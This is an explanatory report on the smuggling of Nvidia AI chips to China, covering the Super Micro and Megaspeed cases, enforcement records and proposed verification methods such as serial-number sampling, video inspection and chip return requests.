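Checking a chip against the list requires reading its serial number. Journalists and researchers often learn about chips in China from procurement notices and data center plans, which don't usually include serial numbers. A match would also show only that the chip entered lawfully. If a licensed buyer sold its H200s to the university in Xi'an, their serial numbers would still match. Nvidia needed no license for the A100s, A800s and H800s it sold before each ban, so any list of those chips would have to come from old sales records.

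BIS can also have a named user on a license but know little about who will actually use the chips, because the name is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant.

### Whether lawful sales reduce smuggling

A second reply is that lawful supply shrinks the smuggling trade, since a company that can buy a chip openly has no reason to pay a smuggler's markup. Epoch puts gray-market prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times what a server maker charges. In one case it lists, a seller sold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million.

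The period from November 2022 to October 2023 best supports this reply. Chinese companies could then buy A800s and H800s without a license, and CSIS, citing The Information, reports that these were so close to the banned originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling. Nvidia's sales to China in those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, though that includes chips for other purposes. A late-2023 CNAS analysis also found that smugglers were moving relatively few chips. This may be partly because the first ban was only a year old and smuggling networks take time to build.

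The H20 displaced much less smuggling. Chinese companies could buy it freely throughout most of 2024, yet Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in about 169,000 chips that year. The H20 is poorly suited to training, so companies that wanted to train large models still had a reason to look for H100s. Lawful chips seem to replace smuggled ones only when the two are similar.

#### The H20 ban as a test

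If lawful sales displace smuggling, stopping those sales should increase smuggling. The United States stopped H20 sales between April and July 2025. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), a Financial Times investigation of the gray market, found that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia processors reached China in those three months. It relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. According to Epoch, about $400 million of the total came from a single seller.

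Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips with the computing power of 44,000 H100s. Before the ban, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s over some five quarters, or an average of about 44,000 per quarter. By this measure, smugglers appear to have replaced all the computing power that the ban had cut off.

But the match is probably a coincidence. More than half of the smuggled chips were B200s, which are far more powerful than H20s, so buyers were not simply replacing H20s. According to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May. The Super Micro indictment dates the first diversions of B200s to April. Chinese buyers might have wanted the B200 just as much if the H20 had stayed on sale.

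The finding also lacks a baseline. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025, or 70,000 in an average quarter, almost three times as many as the newspaper documented. The investigation therefore shows that large-scale smuggling took place during the ban, but not that the ban increased it. Epoch believes the tighter controls strengthened the incentive to smuggle, which is reasonable but rests more on economic reasoning than on a measured rise in smuggling.

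Later events offer some support for displacement. Demand for gray-market chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the ban in July, according to Epoch. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the gray market recovered. The drop could mean that buyers had found a lawful substitute, or only that they were waiting to see whether one would arrive.

The H200 should be a better test because it closely resembles the H100s that smugglers used to supply. So far, though, Beijing has let in too few to meet demand. A US export license makes little difference to a buyer who cannot get an import permit, so the gray market remains tempting. Even a plentiful supply of H200s would probably not end the smuggling of Blackwells.

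### What Nvidia, its critics and supporters of licensing want

Nvidia's account of smuggling has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Kessler contradicted this before lawmakers, saying, "It's happening." On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

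Huang placed the problem further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to server makers. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official told them that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. When asked about businesses that rent out computing power, Huang said it was hard to know the end users because "they're not my customers". A mixed stock makes this defense easier to sustain, since a customer with a real lawful business gives its suppliers less reason to suspect it.

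Huang also wants to sell older generations of chips in China wherever the US government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, called that position "totally unacceptable" at the hearing. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut." IFP, which also wants stricter limits, argues that chip makers have little incentive to stop smuggling because they profit from it indirectly.

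The Trump administration defends licensed sales of some chips while promising to keep the most advanced ones from Chinese shell companies. According to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), the administration adopted the industry's argument that US companies should compete in China because it already has advanced technology of its own. Some China experts reply that Chinese companies would not smuggle on such a scale if they had comparable chips. Smuggling is good evidence of demand for Nvidia's products but weaker evidence that Chinese companies have no alternative. Mills reports that Chinese makers held 41 percent of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent, so domestic sales have evidently grown alongside smuggling.

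Better data on smuggling would not settle the dispute, because the two sides count different things. Suppose that licensing 400,000 chips cut the number smuggled from 100,000 to 40,000. Supporters of licensing could point to the 60,000 fewer smuggled chips and to the records kept on the licensed ones. Supporters of a ban could answer that China now had 440,000 chips instead of 100,000, and that only 9 percent of them were smuggled, which would make the remaining smugglers harder to find.

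## How diverted chips passed as lawful ones in recent cases

The smugglers in recent criminal cases made the export itself look lawful, usually by naming a buyer in a country where US rules required no license. They did not depend on lawful chips in China for cover. Most public information about these schemes comes from prosecutors. Willy Sun, a broker in the largest case, and Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a trading company near Houston, have pleaded guilty. Other defendants deny the charges or have not appeared in court, so many of the details are still allegations.

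### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server builder Super Micro. Wally Liaw helped found the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Steven Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that it is not a defendant. Its chief executive has said the men deceived the company too.

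The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route in three steps:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1.
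3. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Nobody had a license to send the chips there. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and several of their neighbors didn't need one at the time, so false papers naming Company-1 as the user could make the first two steps look like ordinary trade.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specify only that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, so the amount that reached China is less clear than headlines about a $2.5 billion scheme suggest. At the average price of $30,000 per chip that C4ADS found in Chinese contracts, $510 million would buy 17,000 chips, or fewer if that sum also covers the rest of each server. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers went to China, which is well above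 the amount prosecutors have specified, though prosecutors also allege that the scheme grew bolder over time.

#### Why the count came out right

Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious as Company-1's orders increased, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying. A buyer without enough room for its servers is one of BIS's red flags for AI chips.

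In August 2025 the company's auditors counted 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at dummies, non-working replicas that the group had set out in a rented warehouse, and that the real machines were already in China. If all 2,107 were dummies standing in for eight-chip servers, the missing chips alone would be worth about $506 million at the C4ADS price. That is close to the prosecutors' minimum, so the count is not strong evidence that most of the $2.5 billion went to China.

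Commerce Department officials came to inspect in December. On December 18, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say what the inspectors concluded. The case became public three months later.

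The August audit failed mainly because it relied on things the suspects could copy. The serial numbers were printed on stickers, so the numbers in the warehouse could match the sales records while the chips were somewhere else. Auditors who switched the servers on would have noticed, because a replica cannot run a program. The people with the most to gain from the sales also allegedly had a say in who did the checking. Liaw's job was to bring in business, and a hold on Company-1 would have affected one of his largest customers.

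Super Micro's own inquiries did not uncover the alleged scheme either. A board member reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls or knew of any diversion. Fortune (2026) notes that the alleged scheme was already under way at the time. A second internal investigation, which ended in August 2026, again cleared management.

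#### The pleas and the new indictment

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he signed the written plea agreement on November 12, while *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) puts the signing in September. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

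Sun's plea makes the account of the staged inspection much more credible, since he was on camera. It is weaker evidence about Liaw, because Sun's admission does not establish what anyone else knew. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and he will not be sentenced until September 2027, so Liaw's lawyers can argue that Sun has a strong reason to give prosecutors what they want.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, to the case and connected the servers with Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly financed purchases and used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an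 AFP story, reports that Shao is a fugitive and that another of his companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

Megaspeed is harder to judge than Company-1 because it had data centers full of real chips. It acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2023 on, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). It imported 136,000 chips, about 50,000 more than Nvidia cataloged at its sites. Smuggling could account for the difference, but so could several less serious causes.

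Some of the chips may have been missing only from Nvidia's records. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Bloomberg found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. That error is the same size as the gap. An inspector working from an incomplete list can find every chip on it and miss the others, which may be how Nvidia could say in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.

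Others may have been in storage or only just delivered. In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Blackwell product, in November 2025. Nobody could have cataloged these before then, so if the import total includes them, they could account for about a third of the gap.

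Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. Even a small error in the list of visits would matter, because the inspections are the main evidence for the innocent explanations.

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. But the GB300s imported in November were worth about $787 million, or some $45,000 each, which is a high price for spare parts. They may have come from a server maker or dealer that had them in stock or did not apply Nvidia's ban. If so, a chip designer's refusal to sell does little to stop a customer who can buy the same chips from companies further down the supply chain.

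#### The end-use check of June 2025

On November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of an open investigation into Megaspeed, which is an unusual step. The Commerce Department began the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents also carried out an end-use check with Singaporean police, in which they interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls the company's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

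In December 2025 Megaspeed said that six months of inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The joint statement gives no result for the June check. A criminal investigation continued for more than a year afterward, which is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's account, although agents who find nothing at a site can still have reason to pursue the company's records. Authorities in Singapore are separately investigating the firm over corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

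In the December indictment, prosecutors made the suspicion specific for the first time. They allege that Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. Liaw allegedly texted Shao in April 2025 to thank him for "bringing big business". If each server held eight chips, 1,000 servers would account for 8,000 chips, about a sixth of the 50,000-chip gap. Even a conviction on every count might therefore leave most of the gap unexplained.

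The indictment also complicates smuggling estimates. Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases and added their chips together, so any server that appears in both would count twice.

### What Nvidia and its chief executive faced in November 2026

The Megaspeed case became a national controversy because of a personal relationship. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. Surveillance of her during the smuggling investigation had revealed that she was close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. He acknowledged to the company that they had been intimate, and its board opened an independent investigation on November 8.

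He lost his post on November 12 and regained it on November 23, according to dates published alongside *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). *Megaspeed* (Viviani, 2026) describes the relationship as one cause of his removal. Prosecutors had not charged either of them by December 8, although Farrell reports that they are investigating Alice Huang's alleged involvement in the diversion.

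The allegations of leaked secrets are separate from those of diverted chips. On the alleged leaks, Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security or its own secrets were compromised, and China's embassy called the spying claims groundless smears. No evidence of a leak has become public. Huang told Congress on December 1 that he did not believe he had given her sensitive data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

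Nvidia has taken a firmer position on Megaspeed than the evidence supports. It said that claims of diversion by the company had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", but the criminal investigation was still open. Huang also told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. A week later, prosecutors alleged in court that defendants had diverted servers on the company's behalf. In response to the new indictment, Nvidia said only that it was cooperating with the authorities.

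Megaspeed has distanced itself from Alice Huang, saying she left in August 2025, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026). PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) adds that outside lawyers are leading an internal inquiry, and the company has pledged to cooperate with US authorities. Her departure does little to distance the company from the alleged purchases, which date from April 2025, before she left. Prosecutors also say that an unnamed Megaspeed executive, whose career matches hers, kept a leading role after resigning as managing director in November 2023. A seller who checked only the list of directors would have missed such a person.

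#### The lawyer's emails

A separate dispute concerns how Nvidia dealt with the investigators. In August 2025 its general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The New York Times reported this in November 2026, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to pause its work.

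Teter also called Kessler late that summer to ask whether BIS was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia had a legitimate interest in a case about one of its customers, especially after investigators asked for its sales records. The complaint is that its lawyer invoked a senior political appointee when writing to the agents.

The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted or transferred the inquiry. They wanted documents and answers by December 1, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The joint statement of November 16 describes the transfer as the natural next step after the June check. It includes a promise to correct inaccurate reporting but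 does not mention the emails.

Both accounts can be true, because the Justice Department may have taken the lead after June and asked for the pause after August, but they differ over the cause. Kessler's instruction to the agents and the December indictment both count against the idea that Nvidia got the case stopped. The delay may still have mattered, because Megaspeed might not have been able to import the GB300s that November if BIS had finished its work sooner.

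President Trump defended Huang, saying he had not heard that Huang had "done anything wrong". House Democrats have questioned how the case was handled but have so far not established that anyone broke the law, and the joint statement accuses neither Nvidia nor Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

### Shell buyers, new labels and destinations without a license

Smaller cases involved simpler ways to disguise a shipment. The table lists the main allegations in four of them, drawn from Dennis, EconoTimes and the Justice Department.

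| Case | Alleged quantity | Disguise | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | Chips worth $160 million, including attempted exports | Invented brand and false descriptions | Hsu guilty; two others not guilty |
| Tampa | 400 A100s exported; later shipments of H100s and H200s stopped | Real-estate company as buyer | Charged in November 2025 |
| Los Angeles (Earthmade Computer) | Servers worth $300 million | Malaysia as the apparent destination | Charged in October 2026 |
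| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers sent to China | Not specified | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

In Houston, Hsu's company, Hao Global, which prosecutors describe as a shell with virtually no assets, bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. Workers at a US warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and sent the chips abroad as "adapter modules" or "computer servers". The exporters avoided questions about an AI chip license because the papers did not mention AI chips. A customs officer who knew the product would recognize the chips on opening a box. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, by the BIS agent Fox (2025), is dated November 28, 2025, before the H200 policy changed.

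The Tampa buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a real-estate deal, according to prosecutors. They allege that the group received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the chips, and that it knew it needed licenses but never applied. The 400 A100s left the United States between October 2024 and January 2025 and could blend in with A100s that Chinese companies had bought before the ban. The later shipments that agents stopped, ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, would have been more conspicuous at the time.

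Prosecutors have brought two cases in Los Angeles. In the older one, the Department of Justice accuses two Chinese nationals connected with the company ALX Solutions of shipping chips to China, partly through Malaysia. In the newer one, Earthmade Computer allegedly sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then on to China, and $176 million moved through wire transfers. EconoTimes describes shipments from Los Angeles whose papers listed Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that did not require a license at the time. The papers appeared valid when the shipments left the United States, so a customs officer would have had to doubt the buyer to detect the diversion.

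The case in Taiwan is unusual because a foreign government brought it. Prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 servers reached China, which would contain nearly 600 Blackwell chips if each held eight. The case is small compared with the Super Micro case, but Taiwan can arrest people and search offices on its own territory, which US agents cannot do. This is also why Chang, who lives in Taiwan, has not faced trial in New York.

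A judge also excluded key evidence in one of five federal cases, according to EconoTimes, which does not name the case or give the judge's reason. The Houston dispute over White House records does not match that description, because it concerned what prosecutors had to give the defense.

### The enforcement record

By November 16, 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. Shao's later indictment would bring the total to 18. The six investigations probably include a second case involving Super Micro servers, in which prosecutors charged three people from outside the company in March 2026 with trying to ship such servers to China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Super Micro was not accused of wrongdoing in that case either.

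The number of defendants is a poor measure of how much smuggling the government has caught. Dennis totals four cases at about $974 million, with only $510 million of that from Super Micro. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 32,000 chips, or 7 percent of the roughly 450,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If all $2.5 billion worth of Company-1's servers went to China, the share rises to about 22 percent. The real shares are probably lower because the sums include some attempted exports and server parts.

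The joint statement also reports an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers export cases of every kind, so the prison terms and forfeitures in the smuggling cases will be a better guide to how chip controls are enforced. Courts have not yet handed down the main sentences.

In most of these cases, the chips left the United States with papers that would have been valid if the named buyer had been the real user. If a manufacturer such as Super Micro believed the papers, its sale was a lawful export, and the violation came when someone sent the chips on to China. The same shipment could be a crime from the start for a broker who planned that route, because US rules treat goods that merely pass through a country as exports to their final destination.

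The Houston case is the main exception, because the false labels made the export unlawful before the boxes left the warehouse. The license requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries now puts an official check on the route used in most of the other cases. The requirement does not cover Japan, where prosecutors say the front company that bought servers for Megaspeed was located, or Taiwan, where Super Micro's servers stopped on their way to Company-1.

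## Shipping records, inspections and return requests

An investigator can check whether an exported chip is still where it should be by following its paperwork, visiting the site, looking at the chip by video or asking the owner to send it in. Officials and companies already check paperwork and make visits. Weapons inspectors have used cameras, but the method would need some adaptation for chips, and return requests have only been proposed.

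In their 2026 study, Avellar and Grunewald rated each method by how hard it would be to evade. The opponents they considered were state-linked organizations, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to supply forbidden buyers.

| Method | Status | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Partly in use | Low | None to the site |
| On-site inspection | In use | High | Full physical access |
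| Fixed cameras | Adapted from weapons inspections | Medium | Mainly for installation |
| Auditor-directed video | Adapted from similar checks | Medium | Remote |
| Return requests | Proposal | High | The owner sends the chip |

The ratings are the judgment of the two researchers, who did not test any of the methods. Even a method rated "high" depends on a careful inspector, since dummy servers allegedly got past an on-site audit in the Super Micro case.

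### Following the paper trail

To trace documents, an auditor draws a random sample of exported chips and collects the paperwork for each one, from the manufacturer to the final building. The auditor checks that the parties, quantities and destinations match across the export license, the purchase order, the invoice, the buyer's statement of use and the electronic declaration that exporters file before shipment. The auditor then uses the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving log to confirm that the goods moved as declared.

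Reviewing shipping records can show whether a US company or one of its foreign subsidiaries sold directly to a forbidden customer. BIS already has the authority to review these records, though Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so. They suggest that language models could do much of the reading.

Tracing chips through shipping records works poorly against anyone who can forge documents or hide behind a shell company. It also works only as far as the last company willing to share its records. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the servers did reach the buyer named in the shipping papers, and the accused group then repacked them for China.

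Investigators can also start from a chip in China and work backwards. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300s to its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), the rack was in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and Gigabyte is investigating. Gigabyte's sales records should identify the rack's first buyer, but finding the later owners will require records from each company that handled it.

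Researchers without access to company records can use public ones. C4ADS combined Chinese government records with corporate and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes through which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. Such work can help inspectors find a suspicious company, but it rarely establishes what happened to a particular chip.

### End-use checks by US officials

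The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects exports through end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that an item is where the exporter declared and is being used as declared. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before deciding on a license and 1,786 after shipment. These totals cover all kinds of goods, so only some of the checks concerned AI chips.

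Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. The year before, they made more than 1,400 in 60 countries, according to a bill published on congress.wiki. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025 and wanted 30. At that staffing, each officer was making about 135 checks a year. Kessler (2026) told Congress in July 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65. That count may include staff other than export control officers.

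The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works:

1. An analyst searches shipping and license records for risky transactions.
2. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit.
3. The officer visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
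4. The officer recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the rating is bad, BIS puts the company on a watch list, and it may open an investigation.

A "favorable" rating means the buyer is following the rules, and an "unfavorable" rating means there are signs of a violation. The rating is "unverified" if the officer could not get in, find the company or determine what happened to the goods.

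The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of 676 checks, 544 were rated favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS replied that the checks work, since almost 20 percent were rated unfavorable or unverified. That rate does suggest that analysts were choosing suspicious transactions, but officers found signs of a violation in only about 6 percent of the checks and could not reach a conclusion in about 14 percent.

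BIS did not always act on a failed check. In one case, a company that was supposed to have received goods in Hong Kong did not respond and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, but nobody nominated it. The auditors also reviewed records for 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in BIS's case system. For seven of those, staff could not find any documents at all.

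According to the audit, BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year. BIS objected that this figure counts farm products and goods that other agencies control. That objection is fair, and BIS could be checking a much larger share of AI chip shipments. BIS gave a less convincing reason for refusing the auditors' request to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. It said that a target would encourage officers to rush.

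### Checking serial numbers on site

To check individual chips, an inspector needs a list of the serial numbers that should be in the building. When BIS analysts prepare for a visit, they try to get documents such as the license, shipping papers, an invoice and a product description. The audit does not list serial numbers among its examples, and analysts do not have to get any of these documents.

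Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough procedure. Before the visit, the company would send BIS or an accredited auditor its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its receiving logs and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector would choose a random sample of chips and check their serial numbers against the inventory and what the exporter reported to BIS. The inspector would also take photographs stamped with the time and place.

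Labels are easy to copy, so inspectors should also look for signs of tampering and check that the machines run. The strongest test is to have a running chip prove its identity with a cryptographic key, but this takes more time. Inspectors should also check the identities of the people who show them around, because a broker in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant.

Even without serial numbers, an inspector can check whether a building has enough space and power for the chips its owner bought. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, applies this test to the Super Micro case. The $2.5 billion worth of servers that a Bangkok firm reportedly received would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

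Manufacturers also carry out inspections. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia later sent its own inspectors to customers in Asia. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would continue to visit customers after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

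A manufacturer can't enter a customer's building without permission, but it can stop selling to that customer. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Resisting inspections is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

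### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector can detect a large diversion by checking surprisingly few chips. Suppose that a share d of the chips on a list is missing and that the inspector picks n of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − d of being a chip that is still there. The chance that all n are there is (1 − d)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

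1 − (1 − d)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 59, the chance that all 59 are there is 0.95^59, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The table gives the number of checks for other cases.

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (a gap like Megaspeed's) | 7 | 10 |
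| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of chips an inspector needs to check hardly depends on the size of the fleet, unless the fleet is so small that the inspector checks a large part of it. Ten checks would probably have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's, whether the company owned 10,000 chips or 136,000, but estimating a 37 percent gap to within about 10 percentage points would take around 100 checks.

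#### Which list to sample from

The formula works only if the inspector draws the sample from a record of what suppliers shipped. Suppose a company received 136,000 chips, has 86,000 left and gives the inspector a list of those 86,000. The inspector could check every chip on the list and find none missing.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies a method from arms control to chips. Inspectors name a random sample of the chip identifiers reported at a site, and the operator has to produce those chips. This can reveal that reported chips have since left the site, but not that the operator has chips it never reported, so inspectors also need shipping records from the manufacturers.

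The same problem affects Nvidia's later claim to have found the missing Megaspeed chips. Grunewald notes that Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one", but outsiders can't tell from this which list Nvidia started with. In November 2026 Megaspeed announced its own inventory audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit's result will mean little unless the auditors compare the inventory with suppliers' records.

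#### Dummies and hidden chips

The formula also holds only if the inspector recognizes a missing chip. If dummies replace the missing chips and a check exposes a dummy with probability p, the chance of discovery falls to 1 − (1 − dp)^n. With 5 percent of chips missing and a check that exposes a dummy half the time, the inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59. If the inspector only reads stickers and the dummies carry perfect copies, p is zero and no number of checks will expose them.

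For a stock of mixed legality, the inspector also has to pick chips in the building and look them up in the license records. In the earlier example, the company has 5,000 licensed H200s and 1,000 smuggled ones. All the licensed chips are there, so checking a sample from the license records would not reveal the smuggled ones. But one chip in six in the building is unlawful, so a random sample of 17 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The inspector must be able to choose from every room, or the company could hide the smuggled chips in a locked one.

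### Inspection by video

Inspecting by video reduces travel, which matters to an agency with a few dozen people abroad. One version uses fixed cameras, such as those that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material around the world, keeps in housings that reveal tampering. UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald suggest similar systems for data centers.

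Each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate that lets the auditor tell which device sent the footage, and would add the time and location to its recordings. Each would also be filmed by another camera, to record anyone who interfered with it. Nuclear inspectors can add a laser scanner that detects movement around guarded objects, so a cheat would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once. IAEA cameras are not for sale. The researchers found a commercial model with certificates but could not confirm that it records time and location.

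Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The employee shows the outside of the building, the server rooms, the racks and the serial numbers. The auditor makes unexpected requests, such as to open a particular server or hold up a code the auditor has just made up, and then compares the footage with export and inventory records.

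These requests are meant to expose recorded or AI-generated video. They become less reliable as software gets better at altering live video, so the researchers also want signed timestamps and a connection the auditor controls.

A live video feed can be authentic even though the server it shows is fake. A remote auditor can't touch the equipment or examine a label closely, so good dummies would be more likely to go unnoticed than during a visit. Asking the employee to restart a chosen server while its management screen is in view would make the deception harder. Video is probably most useful between visits, or as a quick response to a warning sign.

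### Asking for the chip back

Under a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would compare each chip with the records and send it back. This check wouldn't require an inspector to travel or the owner to let anyone in. A missing, late or altered chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

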